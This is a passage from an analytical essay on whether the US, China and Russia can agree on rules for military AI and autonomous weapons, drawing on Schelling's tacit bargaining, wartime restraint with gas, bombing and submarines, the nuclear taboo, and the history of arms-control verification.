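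Hans Küng, a Swiss Catholic theologian, looked for the moral agreement that a truce lacks. In *Projekt Weltethos* (1990) he argued that there could be no peace among nations without peace among religions. He then drafted a declaration that religious leaders endorsed at the 1993 Parliament of the World's Religions in Chicago. It asks people to treat every human being humanely and to follow the Golden Rule, which appears in both the *Analects* of Confucius and the Bible. It also includes commitments to non-violence, a just economic order, truthfulness and equal partnership between men and women.

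To win wide agreement, Küng left out questions on which the religions disagreed, such as abortion and euthanasia. The resulting text is thin, but he defended it as the minimum the religions already had in common and said it should never replace their fuller teachings. It is also a limited model for AI powers, because its signatories commanded no armies and a commitment to non-violence doesn't help a defence ministry decide which weapons it may build.

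### What the three governments have written

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The current confirmed version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

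The directive permits such weapons. Three senior officials generally have to approve a new one before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber weapons, so it doesn't limit the AI-run attacks on infrastructure that the third candidate rule would forbid.

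This policy may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) promises both faster adoption of AI and "steerable" and "controllable" systems. In a letter to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could weaken testing and commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He also feared that enemies might manipulate poorly tested weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops, leading allies to close their bases to American forces. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence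 bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law.

American targeting doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of the doctrine. Humans currently initiate actions, but the revision includes plans for systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts may be true, since the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems covered by the doctrine.

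The United States is also unwilling to let an international body settle these questions. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he acknowledged that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). This position leaves room for a deal between two governments, but hardly any for rules made by all states.

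China starts from the rights of states. Its Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which it set out with India in 1954, are respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity, non-aggression, non-interference in internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. They resemble Bull's society of states and require no agreement about how a government should treat its citizens. But China and India fought a border war eight years later, which illustrates the sceptic's conclusion. Both claimed the disputed land, so each could say it was defending its territorial integrity.

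Beijing applied the same outlook to AI in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The Initiative calls for AI to remain under human control and asks major powers to be prudent about military uses. It also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs and forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI. Beijing would see American export controls on chips as breaking that last rule, while Washington regards them as ordinary competition. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that Xi is also campaigning for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he called again for shared rules and technical standards in July.

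On weapons, China is less demanding than this language suggests. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it distinguished acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, which have five features: they are lethal, they work without human control throughout their task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The paper is usually read as requiring all five features. If that is right, it classes almost no weapon that a competent army would buy as unacceptable.

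Russia has opposed any new treaty on autonomous weapons in those talks. It maintains that existing humanitarian law is enough and that each state should decide what form human control takes. Similarly, under its national AI strategy, as Pomozova and Litvak quote it, the spread of ethical norms "should not hinder the pace of development and implementation of AI solutions".

These texts count against the sceptic's first premise. On autonomous weapons, the three governments differ less than their moral codes would suggest. Each wants to remain free to build them, and Washington has not wanted a binding treaty either. Meanwhile, states with similar values use different wording for human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" in British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. Forty-two states called for "meaningful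 human control" in September 2025, and Australia, a democracy and an American ally, did not join them. Military interests seem to explain these positions better than moral codes do. The greater danger for AI rules is therefore that rivals will agree on wording that forbids nothing, rather than that they will refuse to agree.

### A weapon that passes one test and fails another

Tan observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. "Human control" is just as unsettled, and a hypothetical weapon shows where interpretations differ.

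Suppose an army sends 20 armed drones into an area of 30 by 30 kilometres behind enemy lines to find and destroy one model of mobile radar. A commander chooses the area, the model and a two-hour limit, after which the drones land and disarm themselves. Software picks out each radar and attacks it. The drones have no radio link after launch because the enemy would jam it.

Under the American directive, the swarm is autonomous. An operator who names only a model of tank, rather than picking out a particular formation of enemy tanks, has not selected a target, and the same would go for a model of radar. The swarm would need senior approval, which it could plausibly get, because the commander has exercised judgment about the target, the place and the time, and the directive requires a weapon to stay within such limits. The case for approval is weakest on the Pentagon principle that the military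 should be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, and the reviewers would have to decide whether a timer satisfies it.

By China's definitions, the swarm is lethal, works without human control once launched and can't be stopped. But it attacks only one kind of military equipment and doesn't learn, so it lacks two of the five features that a weapon must have to be unacceptable. It isn't acceptable either, because China's paper requires that humans be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Since the swarm fits neither class, Beijing could place it in either one, depending on who launched it.

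Russia would have no difficulty. It has named limits on targets, time and area among the ways a state may exercise control.

| What "human control" might require | Does the swarm comply? |
|---|---|
| A person sets the kind of target, the area and the time in advance | Yes |
| A person can stop the weapon at any moment | No |
| A person approves each target | No |
| A person decides on every major military action | Only if destroying the radars isn't "major" |

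The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit contains two of these readings in one sentence. As worded in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Read naturally, the first half rules out the swarm, because software alone decides which radar to hit. The swarm may well satisfy the second half, but if some of the radars also helped to warn of a nuclear attack, the side that lost them would certainly consider the action major. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

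A radio link would solve only part of the problem. It would let an operator stop the drones at any moment, which would satisfy China's test for an acceptable weapon. But if the drones found 20 radars in a minute, the operator would have three seconds for each. A diplomat could truthfully say that a human was supervising, but the operator would probably trust the machine. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

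### Is vague wording useful?

Washington and Beijing have benefited greatly from vague wording before. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged, without saying it agreed, that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait held that there was one China. When the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979, the English text again used "acknowledge" for the American response to the Chinese position, while the Chinese text used a verb that can also mean "recognise". A precise text would have forced one side to give way on Taiwan, but the vague one allowed embassies, trade and decades of peace. Even so, each government has since accused the other of betraying it, and the declaration of principles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 also led to accusations of bad faith.

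A vague rule makes honest behaviour look like cheating and gives cheats an excuse. The repeated prisoner's dilemma from the previous section can show how much this matters. Suppose that in each round somebody mistakes honest behaviour for a breach with probability *e*, that a real breach is recognised with probability *s*, and that either event starts permanent racing.

Let *G* be the extra value of a working agreement over permanent racing. An honest state earns 3 in a round instead of 1, and the agreement survives with probability 1 − *e*, so *G* = 2 + *d*(1 − *e*)*G*, which gives *G* = 2/(1 − *d*(1 − *e*)). Cheating brings 2 more at once, but raises the chance of losing the agreement from *e* to *s*. Restraint therefore pays if *d*(*s* − *e*)*G* ≥ 2, which simplifies to

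*d* ≥ 1/(1 + *s* − 2*e*).

With a perfectly clear rule, *s* is 1 and *e* is 0, so *d* must be at least 0.5, as before. With *s* at 0.6 and *e* at 0.1, *d* must be at least 0.71. With *s* at 0.3 and *e* at 0.2, *d* would have to be above 1, which is impossible, so no amount of patience would make restraint worthwhile. These probabilities are invented, but in general a rule stops deterring breaches when they look too much like compliance.

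Whether the benefits of vague wording outweigh its drawbacks depends on the agreement's purpose. A vague joint statement that humans should control military AI can still be useful, because it gives officials on both sides a reason to keep talking and gives cautious officers an argument to use at home. The same wording is dangerous if a breach is supposed to trigger retaliation, because each government would judge its own weapons by the loosest reading and its rival's by the strictest.

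States can define terms precisely before they agree on morals. The U.S. Department of Defense clarified "specific target group" with examples (a particular flight of aircraft counts, but a model of aircraft doesn't), and two governments could define human control the same way. Liao thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and wants them to do "this homework before paying a terrible price". American and Chinese officials could each classify a dozen hypothetical weapons, including the radar-hunting swarm, and compare the results. They could start drafting a rule from the answers that matched, and learn from the others which of their own weapons the other side was likely to treat as a breach.

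## How has restraint arisen between enemies without a treaty?

Armies have sometimes kept limits during a war without a written agreement, and even without talking to each other. The American economist Thomas Schelling explained this as "tacit bargaining" in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), an article that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Each side uses the situation and the other's actions to work out where the other is likely to stop.

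Schelling starts with people who want to coordinate but can't talk. Two parachutists land far apart and have to find each other. If one idly remarked before the jump that he would head for the highest hill, both will go there, even if the other hates climbing, because each knows that the other remembers the remark. Enemies can find a limit in a similar way. An army that retreats to a river can stop there, since both sides see the river as a place to make a stand. If it retreats even a little past the river, its enemy will expect it to keep going.

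Schelling (1980) concludes that a tacit limit has to differ in kind from the alternatives, because differences of degree give neither side an obvious place to stop. "No gas" is a workable limit, for example, because it avoids the questions of how much gas, where and against whom that "some gas" would raise. Enemies may have to accept a limit that favours one side if it's the only one both can find. The disadvantaged side may still respect it, because once it is broken neither side can be sure of finding another in time. Schelling thought the best evidence that such limits are possible was that they had already occurred. He thought his analysis showed where to look for a limit, but he didn't claim that enemies would usually find one.

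### Truces between the trenches

From late 1914, soldiers on some stretches of the Western Front stopped trying to kill the men opposite. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made these truces famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), drawing on Tony Ashworth's history of British trench life. Many began at mealtimes, when rations reached both front lines at about the same hour and each side noticed the other wasn't shelling. The quiet then spread to other parts of the day.

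Commanders banned open truces and threatened offenders with courts martial, so soldiers began to signal restraint through the way they fired. Gunners shelled the same spot at the same time each day. Snipers repeatedly hit one spot on a wall to show that they could have hit a man. If one side killed somebody, the other might kill two or three in return and then go back to missing.

These truces lasted because the same units faced each other for weeks and could punish a breach within minutes. They broke down largely because headquarters began ordering raids on enemy trenches. Generals couldn't tell whether a gun crew was deliberately missing its targets, but they could check whether a raid had taken place, because the raiding party had to bring back prisoners or show casualties. Each raid also gave the other side deaths to avenge.

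Axelrod treated the front as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which reciprocity produced cooperation. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in 2008 that it wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, because a soldier who fired gained little for himself and drew fire in return. On this view, soldiers didn't need a strategy of reciprocity to prefer peace, and the puzzle is how their armies got them to fight. Gelman's objection seems right for individual soldiers but not for the generals, who did want the enemy dead. By Ashworth's rough estimate, truces occurred in about a third of the tours that units served in the trenches. The truces are good evidence that enemies can communicate a limit without words, but much weaker evidence that governments will want one.

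### Gas in the Second World War

Both sides had used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, and both stockpiled it for the Second. Germany murdered millions of people with gas in its extermination camps. But neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe, with at most isolated exceptions.

Each side knew the limit on using gas because leaders announced how they would respond if the other crossed it. In 1942 Winston Churchill warned that Britain would answer a German gas attack on the Soviet Union with gas attacks on Germany, and in 1943 Franklin Roosevelt said the United States would use gas only in retaliation. A gas attack would have been hard to miss because it would have left distinctive injuries and contaminated ground.

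The European powers had also signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas in war. Schelling, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, denies that the protocol itself explains the restraint. He argues that it gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, and that the threat of retaliation enforced it. The record elsewhere supports him. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used it in China, in both cases against an enemy that couldn't retaliate with gas.

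The limit held even after a disaster. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas, which the Allies had brought to Europe in case they needed to retaliate. The gas injured more than 600 servicemen and killed over 80 of them. Because the Allies knew the gas was their own, they didn't respond as if Germany had started a gas war.

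### Why the limits on bombers and submarines failed

When war broke out in September 1939, Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed, provided their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month, but for about eight months Britain and Germany largely avoided each other's cities. In May 1940 German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, and the British government authorised raids on German industry east of the Rhine. On 24 August German bombers hit central London, apparently because they were off course. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and two weeks later Germany began its sustained bombing of London. By 1942 Britain was openly aiming at the morale of German industrial workers, which meant bombing the districts where they lived.

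The rule allowed bombing of military targets, so whether a raid broke it depended on what the crew meant to hit. People on the ground saw only where the bombs fell. The Butt Report, a British study from 1941, found that only about one in three of the crews that claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. At that accuracy, an honest attempt to hit a factory looked much like an attack on a city. A ban on bombing any town would have been clearer, but it would also have protected the enemy's factories and railways, and after the fall of France, Britain had few other ways of striking at Germany.

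Submarines were bound by a written rule, a 1936 protocol that Germany had accepted, which required them to bring a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. German commanders began the war with orders to obey it. Within hours of Britain's declaration of war, one of them torpedoed the liner *Athenia*, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship, and killed more than 100 people. Although breaches were easy to see, obeying the rule was dangerous because a submarine that surfaced to give warning lost its main protection. Britain was also arming its merchant ships and telling them to report submarines by radio. Germany gradually relaxed its rules and in August 1940 declared the waters around Britain open to unrestricted attack. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

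The political scientist Jeffrey Legro compared gas, bombing and submarines in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), and gave most weight to what each armed service already believed about war. British bomber commanders and German submariners thought their weapons could be decisive, while few senior officers anywhere wanted to fight with gas. This explains some of what Schelling leaves out, since a clear line is easiest to keep when nobody is eager to cross it. It also suggests that limits on military AI would be harder to keep, because the American and Chinese armed forces both want the technology.

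### Why has nobody used a nuclear weapon since 1945?

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders came to see nuclear use as morally wrong, and that this restrained them when fear of retaliation did not. Her best evidence comes from wars against enemies without nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam. In 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They evidently saw the taboo as an obstacle, although they didn't share it.

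Deterrence is the obvious alternative explanation. It explains restraint between Washington and Moscow well, and it may explain part of the restraint in Korea and Vietnam, because the Soviet Union backed America's enemies in both wars. It is a much weaker explanation for why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons against Iraq in 1991.

A third explanation is prudence. Nuclear weapons often suited the available targets poorly, and using them could set a precedent or drive allies away. According to a Cold War assessment quoted in Schwartz (2024), Americans would rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but doubts about its justice would be more widespread abroad, especially in Western Europe. Prudence and morality are hard to separate here, since even a president who holds back only to keep his allies is responding to their citizens' belief that nuclear use is wrong.

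*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) used survey experiments to test how strongly the American public holds the nuclear taboo. Participants read a fictional news story about a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria and said whether they would destroy it with conventional or nuclear weapons. When the story gave both options a 90% chance of success, about one person in five preferred the nuclear strike. When it lowered the conventional strike's chance to 45%, about half did. Press and colleagues concluded that most opposition to the nuclear strike came from fear of setting a precedent that others might use against the United States or its allies.

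Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated the choice that President Truman believed he faced in 1945. As Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017) describes the survey, which took place in July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read that Iran had attacked a US warship and Congress had declared war. The president could order a march on Tehran, at a cost of about 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to shock Iran into surrender. Different groups read about different bombings:

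- 55.6% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the ground war, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.
- 47.7% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill two million.
- 67% preferred a conventional attack that would kill 100,000, as Sagan and Valentino later recalled in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*

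In both nuclear versions, just over 59% said they would approve if the president ordered the strike. The gap of about 11 points between the nuclear and conventional attacks with the same death toll is a rough measure of the aversion to nuclear weapons themselves, which is small.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reused the Iran scenario with 2,957 American adults, surveyed online in 2024, and varied how many American soldiers would die in the ground war. The share who preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians rose from 13.8% when the story gave no figure to 50% when it gave 40,000 American deaths. Support for a strike that would kill two million rose less, from 14.8% to 35.9%. Later in the survey, people who had seen only the larger strike could also choose the smaller one, and total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40%. One respondent called the smaller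 strike "kind of like a bargain". This fits Schelling's warning about limits of degree. When people start comparing sizes of nuclear attack, the line between nuclear and non-nuclear weapons restrains them less.

Even so, about 70% of all the choices in the 2024 survey were for the ground war. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, so the results don't show whether opinion has changed since 2015. More fundamentally, members of the public don't order nuclear strikes. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a 2025 review essay, calls the survey literature impressive but "theoretically problematic" as a guide to why states have not used the weapons. The experiments are strong evidence that voters wouldn't stop a president who thought a strike would save American soldiers, but much weaker evidence about Tannenwald's claim, which concerns leaders and officials. Deterrence and prudence are probably the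 main reasons for the long record of non-use, and the moral stigma adds to the bad consequences a prudent leader expects from using the weapons.

### How a norm becomes a habit

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. First, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt it. Once enough have done so, others follow in a cascade, often to look respectable rather than out of conviction. Finally, the norm becomes so familiar that officials obey it without weighing the alternatives. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point between the first two stages at roughly a third of all states, but add that some states matter more because the norm can't work without them.

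Human control over nuclear use seems to be near that tipping point. Four of the nine nuclear powers have committed to it: the United States, Britain and France in 2022, and China in 2024. Russia is the critical state that has not yet done so. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, Moscow's position is more ambiguous, and North Korea declared in 2022 that an attack on its nuclear command system would set off a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". A norm can also lose support, as the submarine rule did within a year of war breaking out.

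### Which AI rules have a line that a rival can see?

The historical cases suggest two questions to ask about each proposed rule. Does it ban a type of action entirely, or only limit how much of it is allowed? Would the other side notice a violation?

| Candidate rule | Is the line one of kind? | Would a rival see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Yes for the launch order, less so for the advice behind it | No |
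| No interference with nuclear command or early warning | Yes | Sometimes, but it could look like a fault |
| No AI-run attack on vital infrastructure in peacetime | Only partly, since AI may do more or less of the work | It would see the damage, but perhaps not who did it or how |
| No major military action started by a machine | No, because of "major" | It would see the action, but not what started it |
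| Warn of dangerous AI incidents | No, because of "dangerous" | Only if news of the incident leaked |
| Keep dangerous capabilities from non-state groups | Only if it bans publishing certain models outright | Yes for a published model, no for a stolen one |

"No nuclear launch by machine" is about as simple as "no gas", but a rival can't easily check compliance. A missile looks the same on radar whether a president or a computer ordered its launch, and before a launch the only evidence is inside a command system that no state will open to its rival. The Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system, designed to pass launch authority downwards if an attack cut off the country's leaders, went into service in the mid-1980s, and the American public learned of it only in 1993. The rule is also less clear than it looks. Herbert Lin of Stanford, cited in the Modern War Institute article, points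 out that promises to keep humans "in the loop" often leave unclear whether they cover the software that assesses early warnings.

States may keep this rule even if they cannot check on each other, because each has its own reasons not to trust a machine with the decision. But those reasons could weaken. According to the same article, some American analysts want an AI-enabled system like Perimeter to guarantee retaliation, and states that fear American missile defences may come to see automation as necessary.

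An attack on a power grid is easy to notice but hard to attribute. When hackers cut the electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, everyone affected knew at once. Ukraine quickly blamed Russia, but the United States didn't charge the Russian officers it held responsible until October 2020. Tacit restraint depends on the threat of retaliation, and a state that isn't sure who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong government or not at all. A rule against only "AI-run" attacks would be even harder to apply, because a blackout doesn't reveal how much of the work a person did. A better tacit rule would forbid cutting off civilian power in peacetime by any means, though it still wouldn't cover malware that an intruder plants and leaves dormant.

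The Modern War Institute article argues both for and against the idea that AI powers could settle on limits tacitly. Against it, the article notes that American aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive particles in paper filters, and that no similar method will reveal when a rival has built superintelligence. A tacit limit on AI capability would therefore have no obvious stopping point, and a breach would not be visible. In favour, the article suggests that nuclear powers might come to treat some kinds of meddling with AI linked to nuclear forces as off limits. Feeding false data to such a system could damage the safeguards that keep it under its owner's control, which would endanger the attacker too. This would extend the second candidate rule, with the advantage that states would hold back out of fear for themselves, but it works only if both governments believe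 in the danger.

Schelling offers a partial solution when a rival is reluctant to negotiate. One side can propose a limit by itself, and both may settle on it in a crisis if the other side has heard the proposal and nobody has made a competing one. Washington could announce that it considers any peacetime attack on civilian power supplies out of bounds and act accordingly, without waiting for Beijing to sign anything. Schelling also saw that a government might refuse even to discuss limits because an enemy that fears a war can't be contained is less likely to start one.

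Autonomous weapons could also make improvised limits harder to reach. The trench truces depended on soldiers who noticed a lull, guessed what it meant and deliberately missed. The radar-hunting swarm described earlier would keep attacking even if the enemy stopped firing, and its commander could not call it off in return.

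## What made arms-control treaties hold or fail?

Rivals who negotiate in peacetime can agree on far more detailed limits than enemies can find during a battle. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that even states preparing to fight each other share interests in making war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. They used "arms control" to mean any military cooperation between potential enemies that served these interests, and Acton, McDonald and Vaddi still use the term that way.

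Rival states seldom agree to limit their arms, even when both could gain. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). The paper finds the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to do this because of everything else the inspectors would see.

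### Why inspection can kill a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can build a new weapon and the other can monitor the first. For a deal to work, the monitoring state must be likely enough to catch cheating that the other won't try it (transparency). But it must not learn so much that it would rather use the information to attack or win an arms race than keep the deal (security).

Some invented numbers show how these requirements can clash. Suppose peace is worth 1 per round to the two states together, and each gives the next round 0.9 of the weight of the present one, so that lasting peace is worth 10. A war would leave the monitoring state with 5.5 and the other with 3.5, destroying 1. A round of secret arming costs 0.2 and has a 20% chance of producing a weapon that raises the second state's value to 7.5. If τ is the chance of catching an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, the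 formula for a deal becomes

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × (7.5 − 3.5) − 0.2.

The left side is the most a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. The deal works if τ is at least 0.47. If spies and satellites already reach that threshold, the states need no inspectors, an arrangement Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal.

Now suppose spies and satellites catch only 30% of attempts. Inspectors would raise this to 60%, but they would also bring home information that helps the monitoring state in a war and hurts the other equally. A deal is still possible if that information is worth 0.3, but not if it is worth 0.5, because the two states could then expect a combined 10.07 from breaking the agreement, and there is only 10 to share.

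In the model, a deal is always possible if inspectors would learn nothing useful beyond whether the other side is complying, no matter how tempting the weapon is. So negotiators may do better to look for ways to verify compliance that reveal little else than to demand more intrusive inspections.

### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites couldn't count these missiles reliably because their mobile launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, Washington proposed inspections at any time and in any place. Moscow refused because it expected the inspectors to spy. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American plants working on stealth technology and radar. Coe and Vaynman report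 that the CIA recommended doing without inspections.

The solution was a narrower check. The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 missile at the same factory as the similar-looking SS-25, which it could keep. American inspectors at the factory gate used an X-ray device to measure part of the missile inside its closed canister, which was enough to tell the two types apart. Fujimoto and Benz describe another instrument, which distinguished the missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Meanwhile, Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide disorder in the armed forces, and that exposing it would be embarrassing but wouldn't change the balance of power.

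Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001 as planned. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security offices. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it had another reason to keep inspectors out, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. The case suggests that refusing inspections is poor evidence of cheating.

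### How does AI score?

A treaty that can be checked also needs governments that want it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that success depends on whether a limit is desirable, meaning that the weapon seems more horrible than useful, and whether it is feasible. A limit is feasible mainly when it draws a clear line, when countries can comply and check that others do, and when only a few countries need to take part for it to work.

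| Factor | What favours a limit | How AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Horror | The weapon causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately or makes crises more dangerous | Uncertain, since people may not see the harm until somebody uses it |
| Military value | Low, or another weapon does the job | Poor, because armed forces expect AI to change war |
| Clear line | A simple ban, such as "no gas" | Poor for AI in general, better for a named use |
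| Number of parties | Few states have the technology | Poor for common uses, better if advanced chips stay scarce |
| Ease of checking | A breach is visible from outside | Poor, because a smart missile can look like a dumb one and its owner can change the software after inspectors leave |

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on all military AI is probably unworkable but that states may be able to limit particular uses. The rule against interfering with a rival's nuclear command scores well on every factor except ease of checking, partly because it mainly concerns the nine nuclear powers. But the factors have no weights, so we can't use them to predict whether four good scores outweigh one bad one. It is also easier to judge a weapon useless after a ban on it has held.

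### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors, but a state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. From the early 1970s it ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. The West learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed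 one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it doubted their military value, but it still didn't want inspectors looking closely at its laboratories. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write that even after the Soviet programme came to light, Washington passed up the chance of routine inspections in Russia, mainly to protect its own biodefence work. In 2001 it also rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention.

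Scharre and Lamberth count the modern ban on biological weapons among the most successful agreements, despite some violators. That is fair if success means that most states don't have the weapon. It is much too generous if success means restraining two rivals, because one of them secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history while the other kept its promise. The case is also worryingly similar to AI, since the work fits inside ordinary-looking laboratories and much of it has a peaceful use.

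### Missiles: limits both sides could count

The strategic arms treaties were easier to verify. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with on-site inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos and submarine launch tubes, so the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a cap on those launchers instead of on the missiles themselves.

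The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day in May 1972, worked the same way. It allowed each country two missile-defence sites, reduced to one in 1974, and forbade interference with the satellites that checked compliance. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and tore the radar down.

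*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty served disarmament, stability and advantage at once. Its American supporters therefore didn't have to agree on why they wanted it. Many in Congress were reluctant to pay for missile defences, so the United States could stop a Soviet build-up by giving up something it might never have built. By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone, Russia was weak, and President George W. Bush wanted defences against states such as North Korea. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended the following June. Russia abandoned another arms treaty, START II, the next day.

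Ending the ABM Treaty did not require either side to cheat. Coe and Vaynman's model explains well why states do or don't make a deal, but it is less useful for explaining why a treaty ends this way, because its parameters stay fixed as politics changes. The treaty looks more like what Rawls called a modus vivendi, an agreement that lasts only while it suits each side's interests.

New START, in force from February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each to inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Egel and Vaynman's *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) describes the relief at the treaty's extension that year, but inspections had already stopped because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia suspended its participation in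 the treaty's transparency measures in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Vladimir Putin said the West was helping Ukraine attack the same air bases that Western inspectors wanted to visit.

This may have been partly a pretext, since Moscow had good reason to seek leverage over Western aid to Ukraine. But it is also the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. A detail about an air base is fairly harmless in peacetime but may help an enemy choose targets in a war. Rivals could likewise accept inspections of AI facilities when relations are calm, then lose them in a crisis, when they would be most useful.

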